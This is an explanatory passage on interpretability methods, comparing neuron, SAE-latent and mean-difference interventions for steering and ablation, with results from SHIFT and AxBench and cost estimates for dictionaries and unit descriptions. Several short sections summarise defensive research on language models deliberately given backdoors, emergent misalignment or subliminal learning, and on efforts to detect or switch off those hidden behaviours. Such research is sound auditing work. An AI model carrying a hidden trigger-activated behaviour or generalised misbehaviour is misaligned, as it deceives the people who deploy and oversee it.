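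Banning nonlinear maps would be too strict, since some networks, such as the recurrent ones with onion-like codes, store information nonlinearly. So when a nonlinear map scores better than a rotation, the network could contain a variable that rotations miss, or the map itself could have created the variable.

A control on networks with random weights would help to tell these apart. Geiger and colleagues ran one for ordinary DAS, using untrained networks that scored at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't raise interchange accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Even a rotation can exploit accidental structure if there is enough of it, and a nonlinear map could probably exploit much more. The score on an untrained network of the same size is therefore a better baseline than chance.

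## Comparing the effects of neuron-level and feature-level interventions

Suppose we want a language model to write about baseball, or to stop writing about it. We have found a neuron, an SAE latent and a mean-difference direction that all seem to represent baseball. Interventions on the three are more alike than they look, so it helps to work out what each does to the model's activations before choosing one.

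### The arithmetic of each change

An MLP adds the sum of aᵢdᵢ over all its neurons to the residual stream, where aᵢ is neuron i's activation and dᵢ is its output vector. If we multiply the activation of neuron j by c, every other term stays the same, so the stream changes by:

(c − 1) × aⱼ × dⱼ

Nothing else in the model uses aⱼ, so all later effects come from this single change along the neuron's output vector. Setting c to 0 ablates the neuron, and setting it to 2 doubles its contribution.

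*Clamping* a latent means holding it at a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do it as follows:

1. Run the SAE on the activation vector x and record the error, e = x − x̂.
2. Replace the latent's value f with α.
3. Decode the latents and add e back.

The decoder only adds up directions, so everything cancels except the change in one latent, whose decoder direction is d:

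x′ = x + (α − f) × d

For any other direction v of length one, we can add a multiple of it or project it out:

x′ = x + αv  
x′ = x − (v · x)v

All of these operations move the activation vector along a fixed line. They differ in which line they use and how far they move the vector at each token. To see the second difference, suppose the neuron, the latent and the mean difference all share one unit vector. At the token "baseball", the neuron and the latent both have the value 4, and the stream's total projection onto the vector is 7. At the token "the", both have the value 0 and the projection is 1.

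| Operation | Change at "baseball" | Change at "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Double the neuron | +4 | 0 |
| Clamp the latent at 5 | +1 | +5 |
| Add 2.5 times the direction | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Ablate the neuron or the latent | −4 | 0 |
| Project out the direction | −7 | −1 |

Doubling the neuron's activation has an effect only where the text is already about baseball. To introduce baseball into other text, we would have to set the activation to a fixed value or add the neuron's output vector at every token. Projecting out the direction removes more than ablating the neuron does, because other neurons and attention heads also write along that direction.

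### What a fair comparison needs

Neuron-level and feature-level interventions should be compared at the same layer. An intervention in an earlier layer passes through more blocks, which can amplify or undo its effect, so a difference caused by the choice of layer can be mistaken for a difference between neurons and features.

The changes should also be the same size, which is harder to arrange. Ablating 50 latents is a larger change than ablating 50 neurons if the latents write longer vectors. Matching the lengths of the vectors may not match their effects, since Hewitt found a vector that steers for four different tasks at four different lengths. It is safer to try each method at many strengths and compare what they achieve for the same amount of damage.

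Suppose scaling a neuron changes 80% of the target answers as intended and spoils 30% of the others, while clamping a latent changes 60% and spoils 5%. We can't tell which is better until we weaken the change to the neuron. If it then changes 65% of the target answers and spoils 4% of the others, scaling the neuron is the better choice. Researchers should pick the strength on one set of prompts and report the result on another, because the best of many noisy scores usually overstates the true effect.

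Comparing neuron-level and feature-level interventions requires an on-target measure, which checks whether the intended behaviour changed, and an off-target measure, which checks what else changed. Off-target damage is easy to overlook. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt) in 16 models. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm steering does to a model's written answers. That makes sense, since a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter, while a paragraph needs a long run of good tokens.

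Their experiment also shows why a random baseline matters. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to catch models with backdoors, and steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Strong enough steering in any direction will stop a backdoor, because it stops the model from doing anything coherent. A direction should therefore be compared with a random direction of the same length, and a neuron with a random neuron that is about as active. Doing nothing is also a useful baseline, since on RAVEL it would have scored about 50 out of 100, more than several real methods.

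Lastly, the methods being compared should use the same information. A direction trained on a hundred labelled examples will probably beat a neuron that somebody picked by reading its description, but that advantage may come from the labels rather than from the kind of unit.

### Removing gender from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct comparison of neurons and SAE features. Marks, Rager and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as its input had dimensions. They then looked for the units responsible for subject-verb agreement, using the sentences and measures that Arora and colleagues later adopted.

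Fewer than 100 SAE units explained most of the model's preference for the correct verb, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. Ablating a few SAE units was enough to remove the preference, but getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds.

These counts exaggerate the gap because the SAE units include error terms. Each error term is a vector with 512 entries in this model, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing one with a neuron is unfair. When they removed the error terms for the residual stream, the circuit could no longer come close to full performance.

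They also tested whether somebody could use the latents to repair a classifier. The classifier predicts a person's profession from Pythia-70M's activations on a short biography. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could do equally well by learning profession or gender. A test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses showed that it had learned mostly gender.

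To repair it, Marks and colleagues used a method they call SHIFT:

1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's predictions, which in this case contained 67 latents.
2. Read the examples that activate each latent, along with the tokens it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. They judged 55 of the latents irrelevant.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier a little more on the original data.

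They planned to do the same with neurons, but could make sense of almost none of them. So they gave the neurons an advantage by using the labels in the balanced test set to find the 55 with the largest effect on gender predictions. They replaced the activations of those neurons with their averages. They also used the labels to choose 55 latents.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
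|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents removed, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the second column. SHIFT brought the classifier close to this without using any labels that separate gender from profession, and after further training the classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. This result is useful whatever we conclude about neurons.

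The first of two weaknesses in SHIFT's comparison with neurons is its choice of neurons. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any axis of a vector in the model, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it, and their neuron circuits used the axes of the same outputs and residual streams as the SAEs. Arora and colleagues later challenged this choice, citing the hundredfold difference in circuit size between MLP outputs and MLP activations. We would therefore expect the axes in SHIFT's baseline to be hard to interpret.

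The second weakness is that the experiment removed equal numbers of neurons and latents, which probably changed the model by different amounts. If a behaviour involves 15 times as many of these neurons as latents, removing 55 neurons will leave much more of it in place than removing 55 latents. SHIFT would be worth repeating on MLP activations in a newer model, removing as many neurons as it takes to bring gender accuracy down to 50%.

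### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of steering methods. It covers two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The supervised methods could use 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while each method tries to make it bring in the concept. A language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The total is the harmonic mean:

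score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so both an unsteered model that never mentions baseball and a steered model that only repeats "baseball" score 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others.

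They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
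| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting means telling the model to include the concept, using instructions written by another language model. It beat every other method on average, and its lead grew with model size, with its score rising from about 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn which internal units represent a concept, but prompting is the better choice for someone who only wants text about a topic such as baseball.

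The table also shows that a method can detect a concept well but steer towards it poorly, since the linear probe is one of the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. In the earlier example with plural subjects, the best probe was tilted to cancel out sentence length, so pushing along its direction would also have changed the length reading.

SAE latents show the same split between detection and steering. Using the training examples to choose a latent raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The examples identify the latent whose encoder responds to the concept, while steering depends on how the decoder direction affects later layers. In a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model, which fits this explanation.

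The choice of layer mattered about as much as the choice between mean differences and SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, mean differences scored 0.297 in layer 10 and 0.178 in layer 20, while SAEs scored 0.177 and 0.151. Mean differences in layer 20 therefore did about as well as SAEs in layer 10. Even within the same layer, mean differences beat SAEs on only 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half, while ReFT-r1 beat SAEs on 81.8%.

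The low scores for SAEs are surprising in one way, because Wu and colleagues took the concepts from descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. But the descriptions were generated by an automatic process that tends to capture particular tokens and miss broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor result to this. For the smaller model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base version, although they were steering the chat version.

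SAEs can do better on narrower tasks. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and others on stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code, where no other method gave a better balance between control and side effects than SAEs.

AxBench shows that a learned dictionary can perform worse than a direction fitted to a few labelled examples, but it didn't test MLP neurons, so we can't use it to rank neurons against latents.

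### Choosing latents by their effects

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions. They matched latents to concepts using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with labels such as "baseball":

1. For each post, calculate the share of tokens on which a latent is active.
2. Predict that the post has a certain tag if this share is above a threshold.
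3. Score the match by how many of the predictions are right and how many of the tagged posts they cover, with a correction for how common the tag is.
4. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, and drop latents that score low on a separate measure of how well they are likely to steer.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

Jørgensen and Hansen then steered Gemma 2 9B by clamping these latents and scored the answers as AxBench does. They chose a separate strength for each latent by cross-validation, with 20 instructions per pair. Steering with the latents came close to the score AxBench reports for LoRA but stayed below prompting. They tuned the method on layer 32 and held out layer 17 as a check.

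The switch from adding a direction d to clamping a latent probably explains little of the improvement. Clamping a latent at α, here between 100 and 575, adds (α − f)d, where f is the latent's original activation. On most tokens f is zero, so clamping is the same as adding αd. The choice of latents must matter much more.

That choice also favours the new method in the comparison with LoRA. LoRA had to steer towards every concept on a fixed list, while the new method keeps only concepts for which it has found a well-matched latent that is likely to steer well. The result is good evidence that some latents steer much better than AxBench suggested and that people had been picking the wrong ones, but it doesn't show that an SAE will contain a good steering latent for any given concept.

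Jørgensen and Hansen found usable latents in both sparser and denser SAEs. Wang and others had suggested that readable latents steer better mainly in very sparse ones.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In the second part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap compare individual MLP neurons with trained tools. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatic description and the words that the J-lens associates with its output vector. Neither method needed labelled examples of the target behaviour.

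The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. AxBench found a similar pattern for latents, which detected poorly when chosen by description and well when chosen with examples. Labels seem to help with detection whichever unit we use. Shone and Dunlap's neurons are therefore most attractive when nobody has collected examples yet, as with a new kind of misuse.

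The neurons' output vectors worked about as well for steering as trained methods did. Matching trained methods is a weaker result for steering than it would be for detection, because most of the trained directions in AxBench detected concepts well but steered badly. Their steering scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.543, the score for ReFT-r1, so the strength of the result depends on which trained methods the neurons matched.

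Neurons may steer well because the model itself adds a neuron's output vector to the stream whenever the neuron is active, so its later layers have learned to work with that vector. Those layers have had no such training with a probe's direction. Shone and Dunlap also selected neurons partly by what they write to the stream, information that AxBench left out when it selected latents by example. Even a single well-chosen neuron can have a strong effect, as with the capital neuron that Arora and colleagues found, which can switch an answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Shafran and colleagues found that small groups of neurons steered better than SAEs in every layer they tested.

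Neurons have a further use when somebody has finetuned a model and others want to know what changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They worked with models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw:

- a backdoor;
- *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general;
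- *subliminal learning*, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem to have nothing to do with it.

They found neurons behind the trained behaviours, and concluded that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had. They also built auditing methods that find the hidden behaviour from the weights, and the neurons helped an auditor find it. Harabor and colleagues had much less success with backdoors, but they were trying to switch them off, which is harder than finding them. They got better results with a direction built from the trigger, but a user normally wouldn't know the trigger. A method that finds the neurons behind a backdoor from the weights might remove the need to know it.

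### When other neurons fill the gap

Removing a neuron often has little effect because other neurons write to the same direction. Suppose six neurons each add 1 along a direction, and a later neuron switches on when the total is at least 3. Ablating any three of the six leaves the later neuron on, but ablating a fourth switches it off. The six neurons involved in predicting the word after "an" behaved roughly this way.

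Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Projecting out a direction avoids part of this problem because it removes everything earlier layers have written along it, whichever neurons wrote it. Later layers can still write the information again, so a thorough test would project the direction out at several layers.

Missing some of the neurons that write something similar affects removal more than steering, because we can add a vector without finding them all. A method can therefore look weak in ablation experiments and strong in steering experiments, so a comparison that includes only one kind of experiment can easily favour the wrong unit.

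### Side effects of a neuron with several jobs

Changing a polysemantic neuron can also change behaviour unrelated to the target. For example, ablating the Colorado neuron that Tigges and colleagues found, to stop a model from discussing the state, might also make the model slightly worse at writing about tornadoes. An off-target test that didn't include tornadoes would not detect this.

Scaling or ablating a neuron can cause side effects on every kind of text that activates it. Adding the neuron's output vector at every token bypasses its inputs, so the side effects depend only on what that vector encodes. Since an output vector rarely encodes two unrelated concepts, a neuron that activates on unrelated kinds of text may still supply a steering vector for a single concept.

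The sign of the vector we add matters because the "John" neuron writes the reverse of its output vector. Adding the output vector itself would push the model away from "John".

Setting a latent to zero can remove a feature incompletely, because absorption leaves gaps in what the latent covers. For example, zeroing a latent for words that start with S would leave "short" unaffected if another latent has absorbed that word. The side effects are still smaller than those of zeroing a polysemantic neuron.

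### Pushing too hard

A large steering vector can produce activations unlike any that the model normally has. In AxBench, models became worse at following instructions as steering got stronger, whichever method was used. With steering in the later layers, the target concept kept appearing more in the output as strength increased, but in the earlier layers it began to disappear again once the steering was too strong.

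Normalisation explains part of this, because RMSNorm rescales the stream before each block uses it. Suppose the stream has a length of 10 and we add a vector of length 30 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100 + 900), or about 31.6, so after rescaling, the original content is about a third of its usual size. The next block receives mostly "baseball", with a much weaker version of the instruction the model is supposed to follow.

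Scaling a neuron carries less of this risk as long as its activation stays within the range that ordinary text produces, but this also limits the effect. A neuron that normally contributes a vector of length 1 can't easily match the effect of a steering vector of length 30, and scaling the neuron to 30 times its usual activation carries the same risk as adding any other vector of that length.

### The error of a spliced autoencoder

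An intervention on a latent can damage the model even before anybody changes the latent. If we skip the last step of the clamping procedure and let the model continue from the decoded vector alone, the change becomes:

x′ = x + (α − f)d − e

The extra term affects every token, including those where the latent is already at α, and it can be large. The errors of Marks and colleagues' SAEs accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. Because length scales with the square root of variance, an error that accounts for 15% of the variance is typically about 39% as long as the activation vector, measured from the average. In 2024 Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit that runs through several layers needs several SAEs, so the damage may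 add up.

Adding e back solves this problem but creates a smaller one. Removing the error badly hurt the agreement circuit, so the error isn't just noise. It may contain part of the concept we are trying to remove, and setting a latent to zero doesn't change that part. We can train a probe on the edited activation vectors to check how much of the concept remains.

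## What each approach costs

Even if an SAE latent and a mean-difference direction steer equally well, the latent may take days of computing to obtain and the direction a few seconds. Researchers have to train the SAE's whole dictionary before they can use it to study any concept, whereas the mean-difference method needs new labelled examples for each concept.

The table compares the approaches for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, 458,752 MLP neurons and 4,096 residual-stream dimensions. The autoencoders in the last column take the residual stream as input and have eight latents for each of its dimensions. The memory figures are based on two bytes per number.

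| | Neurons | Mean difference | Subspace of k dimensions | One autoencoder per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to learn | None | 4,096 | 4,096 × k | 268 million per layer, 8.6 billion in all |
| Labelled data | None | Examples with and without the concept | Pairs of inputs, with the right output for each swap | None |
| Unlabelled text | None | None | None | Billions of tokens |
| Extra memory | None | 8 KB | 8 KB × k | 0.5 GB per layer, 17 GB in all |
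| Extra multiplications per token | None | 4,096 | About 8,192 × k | At least 134 million per layer |
| Units to describe | 917,504 | None | None | 1,048,576 |
| After a change of model | Check or redo descriptions | Recompute | Search again | Retrain or fine-tune, then check or redo descriptions |

The autoencoder has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 latents, so its encoder and decoder each have 4,096 × 32,768 weights, or about 134 million. Autoencoders for all 32 layers have about 8.6 billion weights in total, slightly more than the model itself. Each neuron counts as two units to describe, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations.

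### Computing time

A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token and six to train on it. An Nvidia A100, a widely used GPU, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. We can assume it reaches half of that, since Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report about 51% of the maximum on Google's own chips.

A mean difference takes almost no time to compute. AxBench allowed 144 examples per concept. If each has 100 tokens, running them all through Llama takes about a second and a half.

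Learning a subspace takes longer because each training step runs the model on two inputs and then backpropagates a gradient. With 50-token inputs and 10,000 training pairs, one search takes two to three minutes. Searching five positions in every layer would take about seven hours, most of it spent on positions and layers that don't contain the variable.

Training one of the autoencoders on 8 billion tokens takes about 23 hours. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a similar figure, about 24 hours on one A100 for an SAE on a language model, though the time depends heavily on the model and the amount of text. Producing the activations to train on takes longer. For a layer halfway up Llama, it means running half the model on all 8 billion tokens, which takes about 115 hours, five times as long as the training.

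If the activations are produced once and shared among the autoencoders for all 32 layers, the total is about 960 GPU hours, or roughly $1,700 at the $1.79 per hour that Dami Choi's group paid in 2024. This best case assumes no failed runs and no experiments to find good settings. However, Gao and colleagues found a way to skip the inactive latents in nearly every step of training, which in theory makes training up to six times more efficient.

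### What the released suites took

Many research groups can afford a few thousand dollars, but people usually want more than one dictionary per layer, which is why Lieberum and colleagues call SAEs expensive compared with probes and steering vectors. Gemma Scope covers attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream in every layer of two models, plus a few layers of a third. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different levels of sparsity. Some have about a million latents.

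This took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. By the same arithmetic, that is over 110,000 A100 hours and would cost about $200,000, more than 100 times the estimate for our one set of Llama autoencoders.

Storage was a problem too. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes, and Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes altogether. They stored activations rather than running the model again because keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than recomputing them. The disks also had to be fast, because training a single SAE without delays meant reading more than a gibibyte per second.

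*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has eight, four with 32,768 latents and four with 131,072. Together they have about 172 billion weights, more than 20 times as many as the model. One A100 is enough to train an SAE of this kind if the model produces the activations during training.

The successor to Gemma Scope covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of storage, nearly five times as much as for the original, and over a trillion trained parameters.

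Dictionaries that span several layers take the most compute to train. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent has a separate output direction for its own layer and for every later layer. Llama's 32 layers would therefore need 528 decoder matrices instead of 32. With 32,768 latents per layer, the transcoder would have about 75 billion weights, nine times as many as the model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reduced the work by skipping inactive latents and starting from dictionaries they had already trained on single layers. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

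### Using the units

The model already computes its neurons' activations, so reading them takes no extra computation. Reading a mean-difference direction adds 4,096 multiplications per token, which is negligible, so a single direction is attractive for monitoring a model that handles a lot of text.

An SAE's encoder has to calculate every latent before the activation rule can discard most of them. In Llama, this takes about three quarters as many multiplications as the layer's MLP. Running the encoders in all 32 layers would increase the computation needed to run the model by more than half, even if the decoders skip all the inactive latents. Most uses need only one or a few layers, which takes much less computation.

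Tracing a circuit adds work for either kind of unit. RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. Using neurons also avoids holding SAEs in memory, which matters most when the model barely fits on the available GPUs.

Dictionaries reduce the space needed to store activations. Storing all of Llama's neuron activations at two bytes each takes 0.9 MB per token, or about 9 terabytes for 10 million tokens. If 50 latents are active in each layer and each takes four bytes for its index and value, the record shrinks to 6.4 KB per token. This is about 140 times smaller, but it leaves out the reconstruction error.

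### Describing the units

People can't describe every unit in a large model by hand. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had an expert describe 100 neurons for only one sign of the activation, which took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed, describing both signs of every neuron in Llama would take 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work.

Their automatic method wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each sign, used a specially trained model to predict the neuron's activations from each, and kept the best one. Describing the whole model cost $15,951 for the language model that wrote the candidates and $5,174 for 2,891 GPU hours of scoring. The total was about 4.6 cents per neuron. The automatic descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the expert's did, with an average correlation of 0.61 against 0.55. With a scoring model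 that lacked the special training, both scores were lower, but the automatic descriptions still did better, at 0.38 against 0.34.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* puts the cost of describing latents at $200 per million, or 0.02 cents each. This is far less than the cost given for neurons, mostly because the method is different: the price covers a single description of each latent and no scoring. Llama has nearly as many neuron signs as our autoencoders have latents, so describing either set in the same way should cost about the same.

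Newer figures cover other methods. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports about 0.02 cents for a single description by GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and about 0.3 cents by the larger GPT-4o. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent writes a description, tests it on new text and revises it four times. This takes 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per latent. The cost is 0.6 cents with GPT-4o-mini and less than 13 cents with the most capable models. Applied to everything in Llama, these prices give the following totals:

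| Method | All neurons, both signs | All latents |
|---|---|---|
| One description, small model | $180 | $210 |
| One description, larger model | $2,800 | $3,100 |
| Agent, small model | $5,500 | $6,300 |
| Best of 25, with scoring | $21,000 | $24,000 |
| Agent, most capable models | Up to $119,000 | Up to $136,000 |

Describing a dictionary costs more than the $1,700 we estimated for training it, except at the cheapest level. Needing no training is therefore a smaller advantage for neurons than it seems, at least for anyone who wants a description of every unit.

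Checking descriptions of latents can cost more than writing them. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, scoring a million latents with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about $5,900 by detection and $6,800 by fuzzing. Simulation costs $36,000 or more. Using a small model to measure how similar each description is in meaning to passages costs about $500, but the resulting scores agree poorly with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.32 against 0.69 for fuzzing.

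Choi and colleagues found that each extra candidate description helps less than the one before, so generating only a few saves money and still achieves much of the improvement. Paying for a stronger model may not help much either. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found similar scores.

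Wide dictionaries also contain many latents that activate too rarely to describe. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 15% of the latents in one set of SAEs with 131,000 latents never activated, and about 30% activated no more than 200 times. Describing them requires running the model and the SAE on more text. Neurons activate far more often, but a neuron with several functions may need several descriptions.

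We can avoid most of these costs by describing units only when they appear in an experiment. Describing the neurons in a 257-neuron circuit would cost about $33 even with the most expensive agent.

### When the model changes

Units from an old model are useless for a new model trained from scratch. The new model's neurons are available immediately, but they have no descriptions. Recomputing a mean difference from the same examples takes seconds, while a dictionary needs its full training again.

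Fine-tuning changes a model much less. In tests by He and colleagues, SAEs trained on the base version of Llama mostly carried over to the chat version. McDougall and colleagues briefly trained the base model's SAEs further on chats, which kept most latents recognisable, so their old descriptions may still apply. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, so descriptions of neurons may also hold up fairly well.

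The difference is greatest for research on how a model develops during training. A researcher comparing 50 saved copies of a model can look at the same neurons in each. With SAEs, they would need to train 50 sets or accept that one set will fit some copies badly.

### When a dictionary pays for itself

Suppose preparing and checking labelled examples takes $40 of somebody's time per concept, and finding and testing a suitable latent takes $10. Using a latent then saves $30 per concept. Our autoencoders, which cost about $1,900 with the cheapest descriptions, would pay for themselves after about 64 concepts. Gemma Scope, which we estimated at $200,000, would take nearly 6,700 concepts.

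The saving per concept may be much smaller than this. A language model can write 144 short examples for around a cent, so the only other expense is checking them. Latents chosen by description were also poor detectors in AxBench, so a careful user will want some labelled examples even with a dictionary. If both approaches cost the same per concept, there is no saving to offset the upfront cost of the dictionary.

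For known concepts, a dictionary makes sense mainly when many people ask many questions about one stable model. Public suites are used this way. Google trained Gemma Scope 2 once, and studies such as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) can build on it without training their own dictionaries. A ready-made dictionary still takes up memory. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents for steering and for finding features linked to a behaviour. One of these for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has about 1.3 billion weights, a third as many as the model.

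A dictionary is also useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for and so can't collect examples of them. Neurons can also be used for this, and Choi and colleagues have already published descriptions of the neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A dictionary for that model is worth training only if its latents work better than the neurons for the intended task.

For one known concept, computing a mean difference normally takes the least work. Finding a subspace takes longer, but it is worth doing to test whether the model uses a particular variable, which a mean difference can't show. Starting with neurons takes the least work for a new model, a very large one without public dictionaries, or a behaviour that nobody has labelled.

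### The cost of reading neurons

Using neurons reduces training but can increase the amount of reading. At 20 seconds each, reading descriptions of all 257 neurons in Arora and colleagues' Dallas circuit takes almost an hour and a half. Doing this for all 50 of their questions would take about 70 hours, not counting any grouping or testing. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

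Circuits of SAE latents for verb agreement were about as large, so using latents doesn't remove this work. Cross-layer transcoders may reduce it. They take more compute to train than single-layer transcoders, but McDougall and colleagues found that they produce smaller graphs of a model's computation, which leaves less to read. The study didn't include a comparison with neurons.

Software can do some of the work of interpreting neurons. Choi and colleagues built a tool that groups the neurons relevant to a question, but the groups were sometimes uninformative. Arora and colleagues later published ADAG, which automatically traces and describes circuits, and they say it largely solves the problem. If such tools work well, the number of neurons in a circuit will matter less, although somebody will still have to check that the groups behave as described.
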